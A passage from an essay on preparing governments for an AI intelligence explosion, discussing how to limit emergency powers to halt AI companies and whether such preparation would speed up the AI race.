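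The danger depends a good deal on how lawmakers write the power. A law could require any halt to apply to every company above the same threshold, let a court review it within days, and give officials no right to use the AI themselves. Lawmakers could also make the power harder to keep than to get. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes that a legislature should have to renew emergency powers every two months, by a majority that rises from 60% to 70% and then 80%. A government could use such powers in a real crisis, but it would soon need the opposition's votes to keep them. This renewal rule protects a country only while its legislature can meet and the security forces still obey the law, so legislators have to pass it before the emergency.

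Preparation might also speed up the race. An official announcement that the intelligence explosion had begun could persuade a hesitant government to spend everything it had on AI, and companies might rush to finish their training runs before the pause. Amodei concedes a similar problem in his own strategy. Being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence on other companies' safety practices, but it also accelerates the field.

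This objection was stronger when few politicians had heard of an intelligence explosion. Now that the heads of AI companies write about it in public, keeping quiet about the preparations would hide little. The objection also applies to some measures much more than others. Masks, offline backups and rules for reporting accidents don't make anyone's AI more capable, so a rival that learned of them would have no reason to hurry. A secret national project to reach superintelligence first would give rivals a strong reason to hurry, even if the government described it as a precaution.
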